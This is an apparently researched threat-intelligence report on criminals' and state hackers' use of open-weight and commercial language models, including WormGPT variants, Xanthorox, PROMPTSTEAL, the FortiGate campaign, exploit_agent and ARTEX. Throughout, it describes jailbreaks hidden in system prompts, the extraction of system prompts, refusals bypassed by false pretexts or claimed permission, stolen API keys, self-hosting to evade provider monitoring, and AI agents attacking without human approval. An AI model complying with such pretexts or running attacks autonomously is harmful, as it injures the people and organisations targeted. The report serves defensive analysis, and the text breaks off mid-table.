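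For open-weight models, the most suggestive evidence comes from software that scam compounds bought. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they had used. Di Girolamo, a researcher at C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates conflict and crime, examined the tools with the Associated Press. One of them, KT Smart Translation, had a role-play chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and a separate chatbot that ran on Gemini. A scammer could switch between the two while chatting with a victim.

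Another tool, CloudSeven, let managers watch workers' screens and generated reports on the workers' behaviour. Its code could call more than 20 models and AI providers, including Claude, Gemini and OpenAI, as well as the open-weight families Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek.

CloudSeven could therefore combine open-weight and commercial models, but the code doesn't show that anyone used it that way. Di Girolamo could not determine which models, if any, the monitoring component called. Several names on the list, such as Azure and Fireworks, are hosting companies, so even a scam compound that chose Llama might have sent its requests to a hosting company's servers. The group that sold CloudSeven shut down in December 2025, which makes further evidence harder to get.

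### How sellers build a criminal chatbot

Hacking forums and Telegram channels also carry advertisements for chatbots made for crime. Most of these products seem to have three parts. The first is a front end, such as a website or a Telegram bot, which takes the customer's payments and messages. The second is a hidden system prompt, which gives the chatbot a name and a personality and often contains a jailbreak, text meant to make a model ignore its safeguards. The third is a model that somebody else trained.

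When a customer types a question, the front end adds the hidden instructions and sends both to the model. The customer sees only the reply, under the seller's brand. If the model is commercial, its maker also receives the question, but through the seller's account or that of someone whose API key was stolen. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) describes a lone fraudster who relied on stolen keys.

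Sellers have good reasons to hide which model their product uses. A customer who learned that it was Gemini with extra instructions might not pay hundreds of dollars a month for it, and would know that Google could read the prompts. The seller can also replace the model without telling anyone, so test results may soon be out of date.

### The WormGPT variants

The best-known criminal chatbot, WormGPT, went on sale in June 2023 for roughly €60 to €100 a month. It ran on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. The seller shut it down that August, on the day the journalist Brian Krebs publicly named the person behind it. Other sellers then began using the name.

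In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) tested two of these successors for the security company Cato Networks. Both were Telegram chatbots advertised on BreachForums, a hacking forum. Simonovich asked each chatbot what it was, then used jailbreaks to extract its hidden instructions and the name of its model.

The first, advertised in February 2025, identified itself as Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. Simonovich concluded that the seller was using xAI's API with a jailbreak in the system prompt. A few days after he first extracted that prompt, the bot produced a new version in which the seller had added instructions not to reveal it.

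Models that misidentify themselves mostly name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so "Grok" is more believable than "ChatGPT" would have been. The seller could have run its own copy of Grok instead of using xAI's API, because xAI had released the weights of an early version in 2024. But that model was so large that a small seller would probably have found the API much easier.

The second variant dates from October 2024, and its Telegram channel had about 7,500 members. The variant's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The instruction is good evidence that the variant was built on Mixtral, because the seller would have had little reason to mention Mixtral in instructions for a different model. The chatbot also gave technical details that fit Mixtral's design, but these are weaker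 evidence because a language model can't inspect its own structure.

Simonovich was highly confident that the model was Mixtral and thought the seller had probably trained it further on criminal material. He could not tell from the test who ran the server. The seller might have downloaded the weights or paid a hosting company for access.

One variant therefore probably used a commercial model and the other an open-weight one, but they came from different sellers. Criminals could buy either kind under the same name, but the two variants provide no evidence that anyone combined them. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that sellers usually build such products from open-source models and other tools.

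### Xanthorox

The developer of Xanthorox announced it on Telegram in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. The developer claimed to run custom-built models on their own servers, with no connection to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Web access cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency.

Some coverage repeated this as fact. In April 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that Xanthorox had abandoned existing foundation models, and in October the security company Varonis (2025) still called it self-hosted.

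Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It wrote working malicious code, but had no internet access and no information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities. It readily revealed its system prompt, much of which instructed it to disregard rules and moral limits. Its further training also seemed aimed mostly at removing restrictions and maintaining the persona of a flirtatious, menacing woman.

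The researchers wondered why anyone who controlled their own model would need a jailbreak. Their suspicion was reasonable but not proof, because the published prompt for the uncensored Dolphin models also pressed them to comply. When asked about its model, Xanthorox repeatedly named Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's servers. The researchers also inferred a particular version from Xanthorox's answer about how much text it could handle, but a chatbot can easily get such a number wrong.

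Google then confirmed to Sancho and colleagues that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in violation of its policies. In February 2026, Google reported that the supposedly private AI ran on several third-party and commercial products, including Gemini, and that it had disabled the accounts and projects involved. Google's confirmation is much stronger evidence than anything a customer could get by questioning the chatbot.

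Google's account also indicates that Xanthorox probably combined several models in one product, though Google named only Gemini. Google listed open-source components, including Open WebUI, a chat interface also found on a website tied to CopyCop. These components are interfaces and tools for connecting models to other software, so their presence doesn't mean that Xanthorox used an open-weight model.

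An advertisement for a private model is thus poor evidence that the model exists. Xanthorox, for example, was advertised as privately hosted but was not. Counting such advertisements would exaggerate how many criminals run their own AI. It would also be a mistake to assume that every such product relies on a commercial model, since the original WormGPT was built on an open one. Each product needs to be checked separately, preferably through confirmation from a provider or access to the seller's server.

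### The FBI's count of AI-related fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is based on victims' complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It was the first edition in 25 years to include a section on AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that 22,364 of the year's complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The AI-generated material ranged from phishing emails to audio and video deepfakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

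These totals do not show which models scammers used. They depend on victims mentioning AI, and someone who receives a fluent message usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone whether the model was ChatGPT or a downloaded copy of Llama. The totals probably miss many scams in which the AI was convincing enough to go unnoticed, and may include some in which the victim only suspected that AI was used.

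## Open-weight models in state-linked hacking

Hacking victims, unlike most fraud victims, often end up with a copy of the attackers' program, and its code may name an AI model. One such program is good evidence that Russian state hackers used an open-weight model against Ukraine in 2025. The evidence about two Chinese groups is weaker. One group asked ChatGPT about DeepSeek, and Google suspects the other of running a downloaded model in hacked cloud accounts. There is no public proof that any of the three groups combined an open-weight model with a commercial one.

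### UTA0388's interest in DeepSeek

The phishing group that Volexity calls UTA0388 and Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH almost certainly used ChatGPT. OpenAI found signs that the account users were serving the needs of Chinese intelligence. They wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Communist Party.

Their phishing emails were typically short, polite messages from a supposed academic, industry contact or conference organiser. The operators asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone, use regional vocabulary or mention a particular institution. Despite this care, they left implausible contact details in the signatures.

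The operators also asked ChatGPT for help with malware. They discussed encryption in detail but protected their traffic with a single fixed key. Parts of their code resembled malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick. This resemblance, like the shared email address, links the ChatGPT accounts to the group.

Neither link helps show whether the hackers used DeepSeek. A security firm sees the finished emails and malware but not the prompts, and an email's style is weak evidence of which model wrote it. The odd signatures don't help, because a careless person or an automated system could have left them in.

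OpenAI could not confirm that the group ever built its automated phishing system, so the case shows only that the group used a commercial model and was interested in an open-weight one.

It is also the only one of the three hacking operations in OpenAI's October 2025 report with any sign of a second model. The other two involved a Russian-speaking malware developer and the Korean-language operators. OpenAI saw the Russian speaker collect pieces of code that were harmless by themselves, probably to assemble elsewhere, but could not verify what happened outside ChatGPT. The developer might have assembled them with another model or by hand.

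### UNC6508 and the model in the hacked cloud

UNC6508 is Google's name for a China-linked espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research in North America since 2023. CyberScoop reports that the group broke into a medical research university in September 2023 and was still active there when investigators discovered it in November 2025. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes how the group got in through REDCap, software for medical and scientific research, and installed malware that collected passwords and survived updates. The group later gained access to an administrator's account and used ordinary email rules to forward selected messages to itself.

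SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers a Google report, published on 8 September 2026, on suspected UNC6508 activity in which hackers installed open-weight models inside cloud environments they had broken into. A cloud environment is a set of computers that an organisation rents from a company such as Google or Amazon. The hackers could send prompts to a model there without any AI company receiving them, and the hacked organisation would pay for the computing.

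This counts as self-hosting here because the hackers controlled the machines, even though they did not own them. But it differs from running a model at home because the machines' owner can find the model, copy the disk and give the copy to investigators. The owner may also notice the bill. Ticong advises research institutions to trace any unexplained use of powerful chips to an approved project, and warns that they may overlook such use because they already do so much computing.

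Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) says Google's report draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, and on Google's tracking of hacking groups and the defences on its own platforms. Google could therefore have had excellent evidence, such as the model's files or even saved prompts. But press accounts of the UNC6508 finding don't name the model, describe its job or say what investigators recovered, so readers have to rely on Google's conclusion.

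Sources also differ in how confidently they state the conclusion. Ticong writes that Google "suspects" UNC6508, so the doubt seems to concern who installed the model rather than whether a model was there. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expressed no doubt in a statement to the Romanian news site DCNews, saying that UNC6508 had used a local model and that this let it avoid monitoring by commercial providers. China's embassy in Washington denied the report's allegations.

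Reports differ on whose computers the hackers used. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* places the model in the cloud environments of the group's targets. World Journal's *谷歌：中國把AI放在竊取網路上運作以躲避偵測*, which draws on an NBC interview with Hultquist, describes hacked cloud networks unrelated to the espionage victims. Hultquist's remarks about third-party systems fit World Journal's account better.

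If the model ran in a target's own cloud, the hackers could have used it to sort through confidential research before copying anything out. On a third party's machines, it would have been useful for any work they wanted to hide from AI companies.

In a separate case in April 2026, an attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful processors in a victim's cloud account, at the victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE. DCNews adds that the processors were for unauthorised AI work. The case shows that hackers do take over cloud accounts for their chips, which makes what has been reported about UNC6508 more plausible. It isn't evidence about the group itself, because neither outlet names the attacker or a model.

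On the public evidence, UNC6508 is a suspected case of self-hosting and not of combined use, because no published account describes the group also using a commercial model. Gizmodo quotes Google as writing that the group continues to "research how to set up and use AI tools", including open models run locally. Google could have learned this from questions the group put to Gemini, which would mean the group used both kinds of model. Google could also have found the research in files on a hacked machine.

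Google reports that adversaries use commercial and open-weight models to turn newly published software flaws into working attacks, according to Help Net Security. This describes attackers as a whole and would be true even if each attacker used only one kind of model. A second China-linked espionage group in the report had several models to choose from, but the ones named (Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex) were all commercial.

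### PROMPTSTEAL and Qwen

There is much better evidence that PROMPTSTEAL, which CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG, used a particular open-weight model. According to The Hacker News (2025), CERT-UA received reports on 10 July 2025 of suspicious emails to government bodies, which came from hacked accounts and impersonated ministry officials. CERT-UA published its findings a week later as *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025).

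The emails carried an archive containing the malware, which had three variants. One was named as an "uncensored" AI image generator. Google found that this program guided users through making a picture while it ran malicious code in the background. The word "uncensored" was bait and did not describe the model the code called, which was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's standard model for programming tasks.

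Most malware contains the commands it will run on a victim's computer. PROMPTSTEAL instead contained plain-English requests that described what the commands should do. It sent these to Hugging Face, where Qwen wrote and returned the commands. The program then ran them without checking, gathered documents and details of the computer, and sent the results to a server the hackers controlled.

The code is direct evidence that Qwen was used, and it came from real attacks, unlike many samples that analysts find. Google said it was the first malware the company had seen query a language model in live operations.

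How well it worked is less clear. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* notes that Google's report does not confirm whether the command-writing function worked reliably. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a program that runs every answer unchecked will also run the bad ones. The code is evidence of what the hackers wanted Qwen to write, but no one has published Qwen's replies or a count of the documents stolen.

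CERT-UA attributed the attacks with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state-sponsored hacking group also known as Fancy Bear. Google also named APT28, without stating a level of confidence. It may have had separate grounds for the attribution, because it dated its own discovery to June, before the reports reached CERT-UA, and it tracks the group under its own name. MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking groups and techniques, lists the malware under APT28 too, but its catalogue compiles published reports, so the entry is not a third independent finding. The evidence that the malware used Qwen does not depend on the attribution to APT28.

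### Why PROMPTSTEAL is not a case of self-hosting

Anyone can download this Qwen model, and a state hacking group could easily afford a machine to run it. But with 32 billion parameters, the model is far too large to send as an email attachment, so the malware had to contact a copy elsewhere. The hackers used Hugging Face's service instead of setting up a copy on their own server, so an outside company received every request.

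Google thinks the malware probably used stolen API tokens. If so, the accounts in Hugging Face's records belonged to other people, but cancelling the tokens would still have cut off the malware's commands. Later samples hid their code better and contacted the hackers' server differently, but Google did not report a change of model or host.

Google had much less to work with here than when hackers used Gemini.

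| Case in Google's report | Model | What Google could examine | What Google did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen, through Hugging Face | The malware and the requests written into it | Published an analysis |
| PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program | Gemini | The malware and the Gemini API key inside it | Disabled the developer's assets and strengthened Gemini's safeguards |
| A China-linked hacking group | Gemini | The group's requests and Gemini's replies | Disabled the group's assets and strengthened Gemini's safeguards |
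| An Iranian state-sponsored group | Gemini | The group's requests, including the address of its control server | Disrupted the wider campaign |

Google could see that Gemini refused a request from the China-linked group, and that the group tried again with a false pretext, then reused it for other tasks. Google has no such record for PROMPTSTEAL. It could read the prompts the malware would send to Qwen, but its remark about stolen tokens was an inference, and the code alone can't show whether Qwen ever refused. Hugging Face would have been better able to find out, if it kept the requests.

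Investigators also learned a lot from the malware itself. Google knew that PROMPTFLUX was unfinished partly because its developer had switched off the function that would have rewritten the program. Anyone with a copy of the code could have seen that, whichever model the malware called.

PROMPTSTEAL used one model, so it is evidence that state hackers used an open-weight model but not that they combined it with a commercial one. APT28's programmers might have used ChatGPT or Gemini to help write the malware, but neither Google nor CERT-UA is known to have found any sign of it.

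### PromptLock and the problem of counting

The same Google report includes PromptLock, a piece of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock uses a language model to write the scripts that search, copy and encrypt the files. The security company ESET found it in 2025 and at first mistook it for an active threat. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, it was a proof of concept by researchers at the university's engineering school, led by the doctoral candidate Md Raz.

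ESET's mistake is understandable because analysts can't tell from code alone whether anyone has used it against a victim. CERT-UA had emails that had reached Ukrainian officials, and without them PROMPTSTEAL might also have looked like an experiment.

Google correctly labelled PromptLock an experimental proof of concept. But it appears in a table of five AI-related malware families, which a hurried reader could mistake for a list of five attacks that used AI.

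| Program | What AI has to do with it | Google's status | Do attackers use an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to get past AI security software | Seen in operations | No, the AI belongs to the defenders |
| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental | No, Gemini is commercial |
| PromptLock | Asks a model to write ransomware scripts | Experimental | No, the authors were researchers |
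| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks Qwen to write commands | Seen in operations | Yes, on a company's servers |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for passwords and keys | Seen in operations | It depends on what the victim had installed |

Only one of the five is a known attack that used an open-weight model, and none is a known attack that used a self-hosted one. QUIETVAULT is hard to classify because its makers don't choose the model. It might call Claude on one victim's computer and a local copy of Llama on another, so a single campaign could use both commercial and open-weight models without its makers intending it.

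NYU Tandon's article presents Google's findings as confirmation that attackers are now creating malware similar to PromptLock. That is fair if "similar" means malware that queries a model while it runs. But none of the other four programs is ransomware, so the table is not evidence that criminals had copied the prototype.

On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers with suspected links to China had used an AI hacking tool called Artex to breach several American government agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China denied the allegations. Reuters' account of the report, published in The Straits Times as *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, does not name the model behind the tool, so this newer case is just as hard to count.

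In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne says that China trains many skilled hackers and also has capable open-weight models "running well beyond anyone's oversight". That makes self-hosting easy for Chinese state hackers, and investigators have good reason to look for it. However, the operators behind UTA0388 wrote their phishing emails with ChatGPT, even though they could have downloaded those models too.

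## Attack toolkits that divide work among several models

PROMPTSTEAL used a model only to turn plain English into commands. Hackers who use AI throughout a break-in give models more tasks, such as writing tools, choosing targets and planning the next move inside a network. In 2026, several careless attackers left their servers open to the internet, and investigators found traces of more than one model in the settings files, scripts and saved sessions.

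### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and FortiGate devices also store passwords for remote access. The attacker looked for login pages that owners had left open to the internet and tried common passwords, which was enough wherever the owner didn't require a second proof of identity. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the devices.

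Amazon's investigators found a server that held the attacker's tools, victims' settings and AI-generated attack plans, all unencrypted. They concluded that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which they did not name. The attacker used the main one to write tools, plan attacks and help with day-to-day work, and turned to the other for an extra plan when stuck inside a particular network. The attacker once submitted a victim's entire network layout, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining computers.

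A blog called Cyber and Ramen also analysed the exposed files and named DeepSeek and Claude. According to a summary of the findings by Cyber Security News (2026), DeepSeek wrote attack plans from data about a victim's network, while Claude assessed the network's weaknesses. A program called ARXON sent the data to the models. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* adds that the server had folders labelled "claude" and "claude-0" with saved prompts and results.

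The evidence that both models were used is much stronger here than in most cases of combined use, because saved prompts and a program that calls the models are direct traces. The two accounts also fit together reasonably well. DeepSeek's role in the blog's account resembles that of the second service in Amazon's account, which would make Claude the main one. But the main service in Amazon's account also planned attacks, so the match is only approximate.

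If the blog is right, the attacker combined an open-weight model with a closed one, although Amazon mentioned only "commercial" services. CyberInsider also calls DeepSeek "commercial", and Amazon mentions no self-hosted model, so the attacker probably used DeepSeek through a company's servers. That company would have received data about victims' networks, as would Anthropic.

This looks like side-by-side use because both models worked from the same network data. Claude may also have acted on DeepSeek's plans, which would be a hand-off.

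The attacker succeeded mainly against poorly defended organisations. They copied complete sets of login data from some and went after backup servers, which attackers often do before deploying ransomware. But when a victim had updated its software or closed the right ports, the attacker couldn't adapt the AI's plans or work out why an attack had failed. In their notes, they recorded repeated failures and described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". They usually moved on to an easier target. The second service was there to help when the attacker was stuck, so these failures suggest that another model's advice didn't make up for the attacker's lack of skill.

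Amazon thought that without AI, an operation of this size would have needed a much larger and more skilled team. It recognised much of the code as AI-generated by its style, such as comments that only repeat the name of a function. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show which service wrote the code. CyberInsider reports 2,516 targets in 106 countries, but that is how many targets one copy of the software worked through, so Amazon's figure of 600 is the better measure of success.

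### The hacker in Zhuhai

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai whose AI agent exposed the operation. The agent ran DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands on a computer. The hacker sent it instructions through Telegram. In response to one instruction, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home folder, which let outsiders read API keys, target lists, attack scripts and the agent's session logs.

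The hacker had set up four AI tools but seems to have relied mainly on one.

| Tool | Model in its settings | Route to the model | Use that Unit 42 could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own API | The autonomous attack attempts |
| Qwen Code | Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax | Alibaba's API | Two sessions |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | A third-party proxy | Ten entries in three sessions, all for testing or set-up |
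| Codex | GPT-5.4 | The same proxy | No chat logs, but access to folders of attack code |

The hacker used all of these models through online services instead of running them locally, although the Chinese developers in the table have all released open-weight models, so DeepSeek may well hold a log of the attack attempts. Requests to the American models went through the proxy, which made them harder to trace to the hacker. The proxy also leaves some doubt about which model answered, because a proxy can substitute a cheaper model without telling the user.

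The main session that Unit 42 recovered dates from 7 May 2026. After the hacker gave it an initial task, the agent chose a publicly known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded attack code and found 84 machines running Langflow. One ran a vulnerable version but didn't have the settings the attack also required.

The agent then compared how widely people used ten families of software and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. A search service listed 25,209 copies in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but none had the open form that the attack required. It scanned more than 50 others and found none it could attack.

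In this session, DeepSeek found targets, recognised a dead end and changed its plan without help, but it never broke in. That supports a weaker claim than Unit 42's statement that this workflow "confirms a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". Unit 42 argues that the attacks failed narrowly, because they would have worked on machines with weaker settings. But finding such machines was part of the agent's job, and it picked n8n for its popularity before noticing that the attack needed a form without a login.

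The hacker did better with manual work and conventional scripts. They took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that manages access to networks and applications. They also ran commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a programming notebook. They spent several days on a government body in Malaysia, which suggests they were more interested in it than in the Chinese machines the agent had scanned.

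AI may have contributed to these successes too. The hacker had marked the folders of attack code as trusted in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Unit 42 noticed that these folders matched the successful campaigns. But the hacker had set Codex not to store its responses, and Unit 42 found no chat logs, so it is unclear how much of the attack code Codex wrote, if any.

OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after further attempts it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. This happened before Unit 42 shared its findings. If OpenAI identified the right account, this is direct evidence that the hacker tried to use both DeepSeek and an OpenAI model. The refusals don't show whether OpenAI's model had answered other, more innocent-looking requests. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably chose DeepSeek for the autonomous work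 because of the American companies' controls.

Another Chinese-speaking operator left saved files from both Claude and Qwen on a server. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, a report from the security company Hunt.io, describes a program called SecFlow that turned short objectives into tasks for specialised AI agents. The agents shared storage, so later ones could use what earlier ones had found. If some ran on Claude and others on Qwen, the shared storage would have made it easy to pass work between the two models. The break-ins still depended on ordinary scripts, public attack code and leaked passwords.

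### CC Switch and exploit_agent

The China-linked espionage group that used Claude, Gemini and Codex switched between them with a program called CC Switch. According to Help Net Security, the group had the models write attack scripts and phishing messages and fix errors, while it used ordinary hacking tools to probe for weaknesses.

The group was still experimenting, and Help Net Security doesn't specify which model did which job. The group may not have given each model a fixed job, since CC Switch is just as useful for trying another model when one gives a poor answer.

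In the same September report, Google wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. It reported the first such case on 16 November. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a framework called exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. The framework connected to several local models and several "frontier" models (the most capable available).

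When the makers of a popular web application announce a security update, exploit_agent compares the old code with the new to find the flaw the update fixes. It then writes an attack and launches it without human approval. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that this works against owners who haven't installed the update yet and doesn't require finding an unknown flaw.

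Because some of its models ran locally, exploit_agent is the best public evidence that an attacker connected self-hosted and outside models to the same toolkit. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* also describes models running locally alongside models from external providers. The local models were almost certainly open-weight.

One of the server's settings files contained API keys, with a comment in Russian saying they were for the "exploit_agent pilot". The keys are direct evidence of a connection to outside models, but they don't show how much work each model did. The operator might have used the local models for repetitive comparisons and the frontier models for writing attacks, or might have tried the local models once and found them too weak. Help Net Security's account doesn't name the models or specify which steps each one handled. The word "pilot" suggests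 that the operator was still testing.

The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google's report, told Information Age that this was the first case Google had identified in which language models automated everything from finding a flaw to gaining unauthorised access. But NDTV notes that Google did not give the number of victims or explicitly link the stolen data to an attack that exploit_agent had written. The server also held conventional tools, including password-guessing scripts, so some of the data may have been stolen with those.

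### The Talos prompt logs

Settings files often show which models an attacker could use, but prompt logs show what the attacker asked them to do. In an August 2026 study of logs from attackers' computers, Biasini and colleagues sorted the activity into three kinds: writing malware, expanding criminal operations and looking for software flaws. Some of the people looking for flaws wanted the rewards companies pay for reporting them, so not everyone in the logs was planning an attack.

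Refusals rarely stopped anyone. Most users only had to claim they had permission for the model to comply. One model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, but only after the tools were ready. Users' skill mattered more. Beginners got programs that worked but did little and were hard to improve, much like the FortiGate attacker's tools, while experts got sophisticated ones.

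The actor's switch from a censored model to an uncensored one is well documented, because the logs include activity from before and after it. But the first model may not have been commercial. Talos describes the second as an "uncensored version", which could mean an altered copy of the first, in which case both would be open-weight.

The hackers in Talos' study mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). This is some evidence against the idea that attackers have largely moved to open-weight models, but Talos' focus on cloud-based AI weakens it. An attacker who ran a downloaded model through Ollama would have left different files and been less likely to appear in the study.

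### ARTEX and the official warnings

Hackers no longer need to build such a toolkit themselves. ARTEX, the tool that hackers reportedly used to breach American agencies, is an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer released it on GitHub in July 2026 and removed it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. ARTEX breaks an objective into tasks and assigns them to AI agents, according to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*. It has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

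An FBI alert about ARTEX, issued on 13 November 2026, warned that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI also analysed copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. Chinese models were the most common in these copies, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated.

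This seems to contradict the Talos study, in which attackers mostly used closed models. The findings probably differ because the two investigations covered different people. Talos collected logs from coding tools, most of them made by American companies that sell closed models. The FBI looked at a tool many of whose known users speak Chinese. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, The Record identified the tool's developer as a Chinese engineer. Neither sample is a good basis for estimating which models hackers in general prefer.

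The FBI's finding isn't evidence of self-hosting either. The FBI described ARTEX as connecting to external providers, so DeepSeek or a hosting company probably received many of the prompts. And many of the attackers may have used only the DeepSeek model.

One incident in the alert looks like combined use. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks, exposing the personal data of about 67,000 people. If ARTEX was running on DeepSeek, as it usually was, the attacker combined an open-weight model with a commercial one. But iAfrica doesn't name the model behind ARTEX in this attack, and it could also have been Claude.

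The numbers in these reports often mix attempts with successes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attack through ConnectWise Cloud Backup gave access to more than 2,250 downstream customers. iAfrica reports that the attackers tried to reach that many, and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they compromised. According to iAfrica, a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, whereas The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached targets.

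The number of ARTEX installations is also an unreliable count of attackers. Shivam reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX control panel, 1,608 of which were still open to the public. Some of these systems may have belonged to security staff who used the program as its developer said he intended.

Attackers often steal the access they need to use a toolkit that calls many models. In September, Google described an exposed server that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for AI services. In November, Amazon reported that its decoy computers had recorded ARTEX agents searching for such keys. The Vanguard USA reports that the attackers used stolen keys to access the models that searched for more keys.

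Others buy stolen access to models. Google found underground shops, which it calls "LLM Mixers", that sell access to both frontier and jailbroken models. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A customer could use several commercial models without opening an account with any of their makers. The victim of the theft gets the bill, which in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

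On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, according to CyberScoop. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Its statement describes attackers as a group, so it isn't evidence that many of them used both open models and resold access.

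### The cases side by side

Investigators have direct traces of at least one model in most of these cases, but where the models ran and what the attackers achieved varied widely.

| Case | Models | Hosting | Role | Grade of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate campaign | DeepSeek and Claude, according to Cyber and Ramen | Probably company servers for both | DeepSeek planned attacks; Claude assessed weaknesses | Direct for both | More than 600 devices breached; repeated failures against good defences |
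| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek and an OpenAI model, with brief tests of others | Company servers | DeepSeek ran the autonomous attempts; the OpenAI model's role is unknown | Direct for DeepSeek; direct for OpenAI if the account match is right | Autonomous attempts failed; manual work succeeded against three organisations' NetScaler systems and 11 notebook servers |
| Espionage group with CC Switch | Claude, Gemini and Codex | Company servers | Attack scripts, phishing messages and fixing errors | Probably direct for Gemini, which Google runs | Experiments |
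| exploit_agent | Several frontier and local models | Company servers and self-hosted | Finding flaws, writing attacks and launching them; the split is unknown | Direct for the connections, not for each model's work | Stolen data on the server, with no proven link to a particular AI-written attack |
| Switch in the Talos logs | A censored model, then an uncensored version | Unknown | The same task | Direct for both | The second model completed the task |
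| ARTEX and Claude Code against South Korean banks | Probably Claude, plus whichever model ARTEX called | Probably company servers | Unknown | Depends on evidence behind the FBI alert | Data on about 67,000 people exposed |

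## Why actors combine models: refusals, secrecy, cost, access and ability

Few of the people in these cases explained why they used a second model, so most of the motives in threat reports are investigators' inferences. The worry goes back to the 2024 paper *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which argued that someone can do harm by combining models even if each is safe by itself.

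An actor might use a second model because the first refuses requests, keeps logs, costs too much, isn't sold in the actor's country or can't do the job. Each motive should leave somewhat different evidence.

| Motive | What investigators should find | Case that fits | Basis for the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding refusals | The same task given to a less restricted model after a refusal | The switch in the Talos logs | Logs from before and after the switch |
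| Avoiding logs and bans | Sensitive work on self-hosted models, or a move soon after a ban | CopyCop's server | Leaked documents, which Dougan calls fabrications |
| Saving money | Cheap models doing the bulk of the work | The small model in the dating apps | Inference from how the studio divided the work |
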